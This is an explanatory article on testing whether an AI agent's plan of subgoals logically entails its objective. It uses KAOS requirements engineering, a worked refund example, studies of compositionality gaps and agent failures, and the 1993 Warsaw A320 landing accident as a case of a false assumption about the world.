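# Checking that an AI agent's subgoals entail its objective

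## What it means for subgoals to entail an objective

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions one after another, such as web searches, database queries or payments, to achieve an objective set by a person. Agents rarely achieve a substantial objective in a single action. They usually first write down a set of subgoals, which are conditions to bring about one at a time, and report success once the last one is done. Replacing an objective with a set of subgoals is called decomposition. A decomposition can look sensible even though all its subgoals could be met without the objective being met.

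Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system must do before anyone builds it, faced this problem long before language models existed. They start with broad goals ("an ambulance reaches every incident in time") and break them into subgoals small enough to assign to one program, device or person. A subgoal they miss tends to cause a failure once the system is in use. One school of requirements engineers therefore accepts a decomposition only if the subgoals, together with stated facts about the world, logically entail the goal. Developers could in principle hold an AI agent's plan to the same standard.

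### The acceptance condition

A set of premises entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A counterexample is a conceivable situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. A single counterexample, however unlikely, shows that the premises don't entail the conclusion. Anyone who dismisses a counterexample as too far-fetched has to say why it can't happen, and that reason becomes another premise.

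Premises of that kind are domain properties. They describe how the world or a tool behaves, and they hold whatever the agent does. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, Axel van Lamsweerde contrasts the goal that train doors stay closed while the train is moving with the domain property that a train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero. People can negotiate a goal, or weaken it when it conflicts with another, but they cannot do this with a domain property.

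The method he describes there is KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". The University of Oregon and the University of Louvain began it together in 1990, according to *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007) by Respect-IT, a Louvain spin-out that distributes a tool for the method. An analyst who uses KAOS builds four connected models, which cover the goals, the objects that the goals concern, the agents responsible for the goals, and the operations that those agents perform. In KAOS, an agent is any active component, including humans such as passengers. The goal model is a graph, which the analyst extends downward by asking how to reach a goal and upward by asking why anyone wants it. The analyst stops refining goals when each remaining goal has a single responsible agent. If that agent is part of the software, the goal is called a requirement. If the agent belongs to the surroundings, like a driver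 or a bank, the goal is called an expectation, and the software cannot enforce it.

Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, calls a refinement correct when it passes three tests. With S1 to Sn for the subgoals, D for the domain properties, O for the objective and ⊨ for "entails", they read:

- Completeness: S1, …, Sn, D ⊨ O
- Consistency: S1, …, Sn, D ⊭ false
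- Minimality: if any one subgoal goes, the remaining subgoals and D no longer entail O

Completeness means that the subgoals together entail the objective. Contradictory subgoals entail any objective, because no situation makes them all true and so none can be a counterexample. The consistency test rules out such sets. Minimality rules out subgoals that aren't necessary for the entailment. A plan with extra subgoals wastes effort but can still reach its objective, so acceptance requires only completeness and consistency.

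The condition makes sense only for objectives with a clear criterion of success. KAOS classes other objectives as soft goals, and Matulevičius and Heymans (2005) explain in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* that subgoals are expected only to contribute to a soft goal within acceptable limits. Much of what people ask of AI agents, such as "make this report more persuasive", is soft in this sense, so entailment is of little use for those requests.

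### A worked example: repaying customers charged twice

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice for a single purchase, and a manager asks an agent to fix this. The agent proposes two subgoals: list the orders that show two charges, and submit a refund for each order on the list. These subgoals are about orders and submitted refunds, while the objective is about customers getting their money back. Most people would accept the plan as it stands, but the subgoals need two domain properties, D1 and D2, to connect them to the objective.

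| | In plain language | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| O | Every customer whom the shop charged twice has the money back | ∀c (Twice(c) → Repaid(c)) |
| S1 | The list contains every order that shows two charges | ∀o (TwoCharges(o) → Listed(o)) |
| S2 | The agent has submitted a refund for every order on the list | ∀o (Listed(o) → Submitted(o)) |
| D1 | Every double charge appears as two charges on one order of that customer | ∀c (Twice(c) → ∃o (Of(o, c) ∧ TwoCharges(o))) |
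| D2 | A submitted refund reaches the customer | ∀c ∀o (Of(o, c) ∧ Submitted(o) → Repaid(c)) |

Here c ranges over customers and o over orders; ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", and the arrow "if … then".

To prove O, take any customer whom the shop charged twice and call her Ana. One of her orders shows two charges (D1). That order is on the list (S1), the agent has submitted a refund for it (S2), and the refund has reached her (D2). Ana could have been any such customer, so O holds. The premises are also consistent, because all four are true in a shop with one customer, one doubly charged order and one refund that arrived.

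Without D1, the agent could achieve both subgoals and still leave Ana without a refund for a duplicate charge. Suppose Ana pays, the page hangs, and the shop's software retries the payment under a second order number. Orders 1041 and 1042 show one charge each. No order shows two, so S1 is true even if the list is empty. S2 is also true of an empty list, and D2 holds because there is no refund.

Put D1 back and take D2 away instead. Both of Ben's charges sit on one order, the agent lists the order and submits the refund, and the card that Ben paid with has meanwhile expired. The money never gets to him. Again every remaining premise is true and the objective is false. (The subgoals are just as necessary. Without S1 the agent may leave an order off the list, and without S2 the list may sit in a file, so the decomposition passes the minimality test too.)

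Premises can contradict each other more easily than one might expect. Suppose the agent reads in the payment system's manual that an order number accepts only one charge, and adds this as D3. It also knows that the shop charged Ana twice. By D1, one of Ana's orders then has two charges, which D3 rules out. Because the premises contradict each other, they entail O, but they also entail that no customer has received a penny. A tool that tested only completeness would approve this plan and any other plan with the same premises. If the agent leaves out the fact about Ana, the premises are consistent again, but they imply that the shop never charges anyone twice, which makes O vacuously true. The premises then pass the consistency test but fail the minimality test, because O follows without S1 or S2.

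The retry counterexample also shows what to fix in the plan, since S1 starts from orders whereas O starts from customers. A repaired S1 would be that the list contains at least one order from each customer the shop charged twice, or ∀c (Twice(c) → ∃o (Of(o, c) ∧ Listed(o))). The proof then goes from Ana to a listed order, to a submitted refund, to money received, and no longer needs D1. Proofs of this form are common enough that KAOS has a ready-made pattern for them, called the milestone pattern, in which C always leads to M and M always leads to T, so C always leads to T. Here C is being charged twice, M is having an order on the list, and T is having the money back. The original S1 did not fit the pattern because it started from a different C.

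The agent now has to recognise a double charge spread over two order numbers, but it can observe only the charges, not whether they were for a single purchase. In van Lamsweerde's terms, a goal is realizable by an agent only if that agent alone can satisfy it with the variables it can monitor and control. For a condition the agent can't observe, he uses an observable stand-in (here, perhaps, two charges of the same amount on the same card within ten minutes) and a statement that the stand-in accurately reflects the condition. That statement is also an assumption about the world. It is safer than D1 because it covers the retry, but the stand-in would still miss a double charge if the customer switched to another card when the page hung.

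### Four ways to miss the objective

An agent can complete its plan and still miss its objective for four reasons, and an entailment check directly addresses only one of them.

| What went wrong | In the refund example | Does an entailment check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The subgoals do not entail the objective | The agent plans with S1, S2 and D2, and nobody has stated D1 | Yes |
| A domain property is false | D1 is among the premises, but retries create new order numbers | No, though the check shows that the plan relies on D1 |
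| The formula for the objective is unfaithful | Repaid(c) becomes true when any sum reaches the customer, so a returned delivery fee counts | No |
| A subgoal is not really achieved | The database returns only the first hundred orders and the agent takes the list for complete | No |

The first two rows involve the same hung payment page but differ in whether anyone wrote D1 down. If nobody did, the check fails, and a person or the agent has to look for the missing link. Once D1 is written down, the check succeeds even though the plan is still wrong. Writing it down is still useful because the manager can then ask the people who run the payment system whether D1 is true. KAOS also has a technique, obstacle analysis, for finding situations that would make such assumptions fail.

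An unfaithful formula is harder to notice because every later step still works. The solver or proof checker works from only the formula. What the manager meant by "put this right" exists in a sentence and in the manager's head, so a person or another program has to judge whether the formula matches it.

Entailment means only that if S1 and S2 come true, so does O. Someone can establish this before the agent has done anything, and it doesn't show whether the agent's queries and payments will succeed. A bad plan can therefore easily pass the check. A decomposition whose only subgoal is O itself passes all three of van Lamsweerde's tests but is useless. Less obvious versions are more dangerous, such as the subgoal "the bank has paid every affected customer", which the agent has no power to bring about. Such an over-strong subgoal helps to entail the objective but is false or out of reach. KAOS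 includes a question about realizability for this reason, and anyone applying the entailment condition to AI agents would need to include that question too.

### Checks from strongest to weakest

Some checks on a decomposition give stronger guarantees than others, and a proof checker gives the strongest. This is a program that confirms that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier steps by the rules of the logic. If the checker is sound, its approval covers every situation, even when there are infinitely many, regardless of who found the proof or how. Finding the proof is the hard part. Van Lamsweerde calls theorem provers, the programs that help people construct proofs, heavyweight because they need an expert user and give no real clue why a proof attempt failed. He gets around this with a catalogue of patterns, such as the milestone pattern. A logician proves each pattern once,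 and analysts can then reuse that proof for any decomposition that matches the pattern.

Solvers and model checkers come next. A solver is a program that decides whether a formula can be true. To test a decomposition, one gives it the subgoals, the domain properties and the negation of the objective, all joined together:

S1 ∧ … ∧ Sn ∧ D ∧ ¬O

If the solver finds a situation that satisfies this formula, it has found a counterexample. If no situation can satisfy the formula, the entailment holds. For behaviour over time, a model checker similarly explores the states a system can reach, looking for a run that violates a stated property. These tools take less skill to use than a prover, and a failed check gives the user a counterexample to examine.

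Van Lamsweerde gives an example of this from train control. The objective is that a train on one block of track eventually moves on to the next. Two obvious subgoals are that the signal for the next block eventually turns to "go", and that a train facing a "go" signal moves on. FAUST, a solver-based tool, found a counterexample in which the train rolls back to the previous block, so it is not there when the signal changes. The missing subgoal, which is easy to leave out because it is dull, is that the train waits where it is until it can go forward.

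FAUST searches only runs up to a maximum length that the user sets, so van Lamsweerde concludes that it can show the presence of errors in a goal model but never their absence. A solver's "no counterexample" result therefore amounts to a proof only if the search was exhaustive. Counterexamples also need interpretation. Given the refund formulas without D1, a solver might well return a case where a customer is charged twice and there are no orders. This case satisfies the logic, but only someone who knows the shop would recognize that a retry could explain the double charge.

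A language-model judge ranks well below both. A second model, or the same one under a different instruction, reads the objective and the subgoals in plain language and judges whether the objective follows from the subgoals. Nobody has to translate anything into logic, and the judge can draw on general knowledge about expired cards that no one thought to write down. But its approval guarantees nothing, since it can miss the same gap as the model that wrote the plan. Its objections are more useful than its approvals because a person can check a counterexample written in plain language.

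At the bottom is no check at all, where the only evidence for the plan is that the agent produced it.

The order applies only to the first row of the table. A flawless proof about a formula that misstates the goal is less useful than a reasonable judgment about a sentence that states it correctly. Van Lamsweerde writes in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that more formal specifications allow more powerful reasoning, but they take more effort to write and are harder for non-experts to use. In KAOS the formal layer is optional, and analysts typically reserve it for the critical parts of a system.

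### Precedents for software agents

Programs were breaking tasks into smaller tasks long before language models existed, mostly without proof that the smaller tasks would achieve the original one. Hierarchical task network planning, which has roots in the 1970s, takes as input a set of tasks, a set of basic actions, and a set of methods, which the University of Edinburgh's *HTN Planning Notes* describe as recipes for decomposing a complex task into simpler subtasks. The planner applies methods until only basic actions remain. Whoever writes a method is responsible for making sure it is any good. A method for "repay customers charged twice" might consist of "list the orders with two charges" and "submit the refunds", and a planner that carried out both would have performed the task by definition.

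In most such planners, subtasks cannot entail a compound task because the task is only a name, with no statement to entail. Borowiec, Biundo and Bercher point out that compound tasks in the most commonly used formalism have no explicit preconditions or effects. The same researchers have worked on inferring these from a compound task's methods. This helps to speed up planners and to understand a domain, but the inferred conditions describe what the methods do, and the modeller's intention remains unstated. *On hierarchical task networks*, by Herzig, Perrussel and Xiao, comes closer to the KAOS condition. It gives the networks a meaning in dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what holds after a program has run, and proposes postulates that guarantee sound and complete refinement of actions.

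*Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) presents Goal Decomposition Trees, which date from 2005, as a way to specify an agent's behaviour, generate proof obligations (the statements that must be proved for the behaviour to be correct), and then produce automata that carry it out. Each node is a goal with a satisfaction condition, a formula that relates the state of the world when the agent starts on the goal to the state when it finishes. Each internal node also has an operator that determines how its children combine, and each operator has its own proof obligations.

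SeqAnd is the operator most like an ordinary plan. The agent pursues the first child goal and, if that succeeds, the second. The companion paper by Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2009), also titled *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, gives the operator's proof obligation. One must be able to derive the parent's satisfaction condition from what is always true of the environment and the agent, what is true when the agent takes up the parent goal, and both children's satisfaction conditions. Apart from the treatment of time, this is the completeness test, with the facts about the environment and agent replacing D. Mermet and colleagues prove that, if this obligation is met, the parent goal succeeds whenever both children terminate and succeed.

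When the second child begins, the obligation lets the proof use only the part of the first child's final state that concerns the agent's own internal variables. Those variables change only through the agent's actions, while the environment may have changed in between. In the refund plan, the agent's list is still the list it compiled, but it may no longer contain every doubly charged order by the time the refunds go out, because the shop has kept selling. The proof would fail at that point unless the designer added a reason why no new double charges can appear, or a further subgoal to look for them. The formulas for the refund plan in the table above miss this gap because they have no notion of time.

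A loop needs an additional argument because an agent could repeat a step forever. The operator Iter therefore requires a quantity that decreases with every pass until it reaches a fixed lower bound, such as the number of unprocessed orders on the list. When it reaches that bound, the parent's satisfaction condition must hold. In *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS*, Mermet, Simon and colleagues applied the model to robots that clear garbage on Mars, a standard example in multi-agent research, and report that it can be used to prove that the robots' behaviour achieves their goal. In that work, a human designer writes the tree and the formulas before the agents run, whereas a language-model agent writes its decomposition in English while running, for an objective it may have just received.

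## The OracleLadder experiment: every step solved, the problem still failed

A language model can often do every part of a task and still fail the whole. Ofir Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, in work on questions that require several facts. A model may know who directed a film and where that director was born, yet answer wrongly when asked where the film's director was born. An agent that works through subgoals could fail in this way because its subgoals leave something out or because, even if the subgoals are sufficient, it combines their results wrongly. An entailment check can find an omission, but it doesn't test how well the agent combines results.

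In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on maths problems. They call their method OracleLadder because it gives a model increasing help from an oracle, a source of correct answers.

### Testing the steps and the whole

The teacher, a strong model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each problem with its reference solution and writes a roadmap of milestones, which are intermediate questions that a solver can answer separately. The final set has 354 problems with about two milestones each, and every model gets the same roadmaps. A program grades all the answers by comparing algebraic expressions.

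Each of six models tries every milestone separately. It then tries the whole problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct milestone answers. It gets eight attempts each time, and one correct attempt counts as a solution. A problem is in the composition gap if the model solves every milestone separately but never solves the whole problem, whatever help it gets. This is stricter than the original compositionality gap, because the model must fail even when given all the intermediate answers.

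| Model | Solves the whole without help | Composition gap | Composition gap without suspected grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| The same, trained on final answers | 29.9% | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| The same, trained on final and milestone answers | 27.1% | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.7% | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |

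The composition gap was the largest category of failure for every model, at 33–48% of the problems. Help fixed far fewer failures. When a model could solve a problem's milestones, giving it the roadmap alone fixed failures on 7–12% of the full set, and giving it the milestone answers fixed a further 2–7%.

Some of these failures are grading errors, because the program could not parse certain correct answers and some reference answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 reviewed the composition-gap problems and flagged 22–29% of them as grading errors for each model, which leaves a gap of 24–37%. This correction is rough, because on the 74 problems that both GPT-5.5 and two of the authors reviewed, their verdicts about grading errors agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

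Any hint might help a model simply by making it work more methodically, so Wang and colleagues also tried hints that contained no useful information about the problem. The Qwen model trained on milestones solved 96 of the 354 problems without help, 123 with the right roadmap, 78 with a roadmap from a different problem, and 96 with generic advice to break the problem into steps. It solved 119 when the right roadmap came with wrong milestone answers, and 140 when the answers were right. All six models did significantly better with the right roadmap than with either substitute, so good subgoals are useful to a model even before it has achieved any of them. The result held on 38 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed from the AIME, an American school competition. It solved 17 with the right roadmap and 5 with each substitute.

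### A gap in the plan or a failure to combine

The composition-gap percentages are not estimates of how often models fail this way in general. Wang and colleagues started from 2,000 problems and kept those where Qwen3-8B-Base failed the whole problem eight times but solved each milestone at least once. This criterion is close to the definition of the composition gap, so the set was bound to contain many examples, at least for that model and related ones. They chose the AIME problems and a set from the MATH500 benchmark without the milestone requirement, and the composition gap contained 1 of the 38 AIME problems and none of the 35 from MATH500. The roadmaps for these problems had about five milestones each, and Qwen3-8B almost never solved every milestone in a roadmap.

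The label also depends on how finely the teacher divides a problem. When a second teacher wrote roadmaps with about seven milestones instead of two, none of gpt-oss-20b's 12 composition-gap problems in the sample kept the label. The model still failed 11 of the whole problems, but it now also failed a milestone in each.

Another limit is that no one had established that the milestones shown to the models were enough to entail the answer. The teacher's roadmaps included a final integration step that combined the milestones into the answer, but the researchers hid this step because its result was the answer to the problem.

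Two of the authors later audited 100 problems that the milestone-trained Qwen model had failed at every level of help. They concluded that in 50 of them the roadmap omitted a necessary step, so the answer could not be derived even from all the milestone answers. They attributed 26 failures to bad reference answers and 18 to the model's failure to combine the milestone answers. The remaining 6 problems were beyond the model's ability or had a milestone that made no sense on its own. These judgments were difficult, and the two raters agreed on only 67 problems. In 16 of the 50 "omitted step" cases, one rater had attributed the failure to the model's inability to combine the answers, but a tie-break rule favoured the explanation that faulted the data.

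An entailment check is meant to reject roadmaps like those 50, but in mathematics it needs an adjustment. The conditions of a well-posed problem already entail its answer, so if they count as premises, any true milestones pass the completeness test, even useless ones. To detect missing steps, the check must require a proof that starts from the milestones and doesn't redo the missing work. This is usually less of a problem for agent tasks, because facts about a payment system don't by themselves entail that anyone has received a refund.

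The clearest example of a model failing to combine milestone answers is a problem about an area. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two milestones separately in all eight attempts. Given both answers, it failed the whole problem eight times, reporting an area of 5 or 65/4 when the correct value is 19/4. With the same roadmap and answers, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight attempts, so the milestones were evidently sufficient for a capable solver. This decomposition would have passed a check, but Qwen3-8B would still have failed the problem.

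Such clear cases are rare in the audit. The audited model was no longer available, so Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the 18 problems with supposedly genuine failures, along with all the milestone answers. It solved 16 of the problems at least once. Five of the 18 turned out to have defective reference answers.

Whether an agent must combine the results of its subgoals depends on the objective. If the objective is to refund customers, the agent is done once every refund has reached its customer. But the parts of a report or a program still have to be assembled. If the plan lists assembly as a subgoal, a botched assembly is a subgoal the agent did not achieve, which is one of the four ways to miss an objective. If the plan omits assembly, finishing the parts does not entail finishing the whole, and the plan should fail the check.

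Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the incomplete roadmaps, and the attempt shows how easily a decomposition can become complete in a useless way. They asked the teacher for new milestones, and all 47 new roadmaps contained the final answer as one of their milestones. In one problem, Josef travels 60 km home in an hour and a half, first on a train at 50 km/h and then by bicycle. The question is how long he cycled, given that his cycling speed and distance are whole numbers. The new roadmap set up an equation, factored it, listed the possible pairs of distance and speed, and then had a milestone that gave the cycling times, 30, 36 or 60 minutes. This is the trivial decomposition in which the objective is its own subgoal. (Two of the three listed pairs also fail to satisfy the roadmap's own equation, an error that a solver could find at once.)

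After the researchers filtered out milestones that gave away the answer, 45 repaired roadmaps remained. The model now solved 17 of these problems, but it solved 7 of the 17 without any help, possibly through luck on a new set of attempts. The repaired roadmaps therefore helped with at most 10 of the 45 problems. Some of them may still have been incomplete, because the filter tested only for leaked answers.

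One roadmap in the audit had a false milestone, which treated x = 1 as a root of a parabola that passes through (1, −1). This error made two later milestone answers wrong. Qwen3-8B followed the given answers and failed all eight attempts. gpt-oss-20b identified the contradiction in several of its attempts and reached the right result in seven of eight. A consistency test on the milestones and the problem's conditions would have found the contradiction before either model began.

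A small coding experiment comes closer to testing what happens when the decomposition has been checked. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with test cases, and the milestones were helper functions. The teacher, here a model called Inkling, also had to supply an overall plan and a complete program. The researchers accepted the decomposition only if the helpers and the complete program passed their tests. Passing is evidence that the helpers suffice to solve the problem, though tests on a dozen inputs don't prove that the code works on others.

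Qwen3-8B passed the tests in 6.5% of attempts with only the problem statement, 41.2% with the plan and descriptions of the helpers, and 88.8% with the plan and working helper code. With the working code it solved all ten problems at least once, so no problems fell in the composition gap. That fits the view that incomplete roadmaps caused much of the gap in mathematics, but ten problems and one model are limited evidence. Inkling produced an acceptable decomposition for only 10 of 31 problems, quite possibly the easier ones, and the overall plan included instructions for combining the helpers, which the maths roadmaps lacked. DafnyCOMP, a benchmark that requires machine-checked proofs, does show a gap between parts and wholes in programs.

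### How often planning is at fault

The main studies of agent failures from 2025 and 2026 do not count incomplete decompositions separately. For the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a common reference point published in 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied more than 200 records of runs (traces) by teams of language-model agents and sorted the failures into 14 modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for task verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, labelled by a language model.

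The 42% covers the specification group, in which agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or don't know when to stop, so it doesn't measure the share of bad plans. None of the 14 modes describes a plan whose subtasks could all be completed without completing the task. Such a gap would probably be recorded under one of the existing modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes two candidates, "premature termination", where an agent stops before the task is complete, and "incorrect verification", where it approves a faulty result. Both describe the end of a run, and either could follow from a sound plan or an incomplete one.

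Other classifications have the same limitation. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identifies four patterns in 900 traces: acting before looking, substituting a plausible item for a missing one, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load. A 2025 study by Deshpande and colleagues counts 841 errors in 148 traces but puts planning and coordination into one category, according to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes "delegation without integration" and lists ignoring another agent's input as the closest MAST mode. This category sounds like a failure to use finished work, which can happen even when the task was divided well.

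*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers that cover 19 benchmarks. It groups failures into six clusters, one of which is planning and constraint satisfaction, but doesn't estimate that cluster's share of the total. Its most striking planning example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itineraries with many constraints. GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced a fully acceptable itinerary in 0.6% of cases, although it met individual constraints far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of a model with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65%.

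Albayaydh and colleagues connect this result to the compositionality gap, but the result provides little evidence about entailment. An itinerary succeeds by definition when it meets all its constraints, so the constraints entail the objective and the difficulty is meeting them all at once. If a model met each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time, it would meet all ten in only about 35% of itineraries. The gain from verifiers suggests that formal checks help models plan, though these checks detect violated constraints in an itinerary, not gaps in a set of subgoals.

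The best evidence on planning versus execution comes from web agents, which click and type on websites. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live sites. Even with these plans, the small model gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 at 17.3%. Most of the remaining failures were in execution. For example, about a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page.

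Aghzal and colleagues also compared the human plans with plans that gpt-5-nano wrote itself. The model's plain-language plans omitted 4.2% of the human steps and only partly captured another 5.7%. Its plans in PDDL, a formal planning language that states what each step requires and changes, omitted 2.2% and only partly captured another 7.4%. About one human step in ten was therefore missing or incomplete in either format. Human plans averaged three steps, so up to 30% of the model's plans could have had such a defect.

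One defect is a clear failure of entailment. The human step was to search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the model's step was to filter for years before 2015. A results page full of cars from 1985 would satisfy the model's step but not the objective. However, the comparison measures only how closely a plan resembles the human one. A plan that lacks a human step may still reach the objective by another route, and any flaws in the human plan would go undetected in a plan that copies it.

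The two success rates for gpt-5-nano also give a rough lower limit on how often the agent completes its plan but misses the objective, which is the failure an entailment check is meant to prevent. If the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases but succeeded in only 36.4%, this failure occurred in at least 2% of cases. The true figure may be higher, because some tasks may have succeeded without a completed plan, and the paper's main results don't include how many did. It may also be lower, because gpt-5-nano itself judged both the subgoals and the final result, and a few wrong judgments could account for the whole difference. Stronger agents would make fewer execution errors, so faulty plans could cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

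## The Warsaw landing accident: a false assumption about the world

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw while a storm front was crossing the airport. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, none of the plane's main braking devices worked.

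Software engineers still teach the accident because the software did what its designers had specified. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system. The specification depended on an assumption about how planes behave when they land, and that assumption was false for this flight.

### The textbook argument

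Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing by directing the engines' airflow forwards. It would be catastrophic in the air, so the software allows it only on the ground. The software can't directly observe whether the plane is on the ground, so its designers need an observable stand-in, as with the double charges in the refund example.

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, uses a simplified version of the case, which the software engineer Michael Jackson introduced in a 1995 book after a real plane incident. In this version, the stand-in is that the wheels are turning.

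| | In plain language | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| O | Whenever the plane is moving on the runway, reverse thrust is available | Moving → Reverse |
| S | Whenever the wheels are turning, the software makes reverse thrust available | Turning → Reverse |
| W | Whenever the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning | Moving → Turning |

S is the software's job. W is an assumption about the world, and it plays the part of a domain property in the proof.

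A proof checker would accept the argument. Whenever the plane is moving on the runway, W implies that the wheels are turning, and S then implies that reverse thrust is available, so O always holds. This is the milestone pattern again, with turning wheels as the milestone. A solver would find no counterexample either, since S and W can't both be true when Moving is true and Reverse is false. The premises are also consistent, because an ordinary landing on a dry runway makes all of them true.

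On a flooded runway, however, tyres can skim over the water without gripping the surface, which pilots call aquaplaning. The plane may then move with its wheels hardly turning. The solver can't return this case as a counterexample because it violates W. Adding the true statement that turning wheels are not aquaplaning doesn't help, because together with W it implies that planes never aquaplane on a runway, which is false but not contradictory. The consistency test would fail only if someone also stated that planes sometimes do.

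When W fails, S no longer guarantees O, but S still allows the software to enable reverse thrust. The software blocks it because of the second objective, that reverse thrust must stay off in the air. If the wheels are the only evidence that the plane is on the ground, software that meets both objectives will enable reverse thrust exactly when they turn, so an aquaplaning plane will not have it.

### What the accident record adds

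The real A320 relied on more than one signal. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a different condition for each braking device. The struts are the shock absorbers of the two main landing gears, and each compresses only under a load of at least 6,300 kg.

| Device | Condition, once the crew selects it | Response after first touchdown |
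|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift | Both struts compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears | Fully extended after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both struts compressed | Began to move after 12 seconds, full power after 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed at both main gears above 80% of a computed reference speed | Began to work after about 13 seconds |

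On this account, wheel speed had nothing to do with the reversers, so the textbook example gives them the wrong sensor. The premise that failed was that a plane rolling along a runway compresses both struts. (The sources don't agree on every detail. Elsewhere the inquiry's report gives the brakes a fixed threshold of 72 knots, and Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, gives the reversers a wheel-speed alternative like that of the spoilers.)

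The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached faster than normal. The pilot banked right against a crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left strut did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 m later. By then the pilots had tried the brakes and moved the reverser levers to full. They had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

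The bank explains only part of the delay. At high speed, a wing with flaps fully extended still carries most of the plane's weight. Leyman estimates that at 152 knots the wings supported 51.5 tonnes and left 7.3 tonnes on the ground, but the two struts needed a combined 12.6 tonnes. Even in a level landing, the devices would have stayed locked for about four seconds, until the airspeed fell to about 143 knots.

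Aquaplaning affected the spoilers and brakes. Leyman argues that because of it, the tyres on the runway never spun up to the required speed, so the spoilers' second condition could not be met, and that the official report underestimates this effect. The inquiry thought aquaplaning probably began at touchdown, but found it fully developed only on the last, concrete part of the runway.

A better premise might have saved the plane, as might other changes. Leyman calculates that the plane needed about 3,160 m to stop. That would have fallen to 2,745 m if the devices had responded at once, and to 2,225 m if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind, because the struts would then have compressed in time. He had earlier connections with Airbus, and his model includes some estimated values, but it closely reproduces the recorded distance. The inquiry named the crew's decisions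 as the cause and said that the design of the braking logic and gaps in the manual affected their actions. Leyman thinks it is unhelpful to single out one cause.

### Obstacle analysis

Obstacle analysis is the KAOS technique for finding false assumptions like W. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define an obstacle to a goal G by two conditions, where B is the candidate obstacle and D the known domain properties:

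- Obstruction: B, D ⊨ ¬G
- Possibility: B, D ⊭ false

The first condition means that G fails whenever B occurs. The second rules out candidates that contradict what is known about the world. To find obstacles, an analyst negates the goal and works backwards, a procedure called regression. For the wheel assumption W, it goes as follows:

1. Negate W. At some moment the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning.
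2. Look for conditions that turning wheels require. The wheels must be extended, must not be blocked and must not be aquaplaning.
3. Reverse one of these. If the wheels are aquaplaning, they are not turning.
4. Substitute this into the negation. W fails if the plane is moving on the runway and aquaplaning.
5. Check that this can happen.

The analyst can repeat the procedure to find causes of the obstacle. The Warsaw inquiry listed three likely causes of aquaplaning: water on the runway, a high touchdown speed and worn tyres.

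Applying the same method to the real premise about the struts would have revealed the danger with simple arithmetic. Both struts compress only if the wheels carry at least 12.6 tonnes. The wheels carry the plane's weight minus its lift, and lift grows with airspeed. The premise therefore fails for a plane of this weight rolling with full flaps at more than about 143 knots.

Whether that danger was realistic depended on how fast pilots were allowed to land. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots when they expected wind shear, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather. Airbus's own limit of 15 knots left a margin of 8 knots, but Flight 2904 reached 29 knots above normal.

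Once analysts have an obstacle, they can prevent it, make it less likely, limit its consequences, weaken the goal or give the task to a different agent. The responses to Warsaw include several of these:

- The inquiry recommended studying an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, which would let the pilots decide that the plane had landed.
- Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa recommended less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces lift and makes the obstacle less likely.
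- He also heard that Airbus added logic to remove some of the lift immediately after touchdown, in effect a new subgoal that helps the struts to compress.
- Leyman mentions the A330 and A340, whose logic required only one main gear and the nose gear to be on the ground. This replaces the premise with a weaker one.

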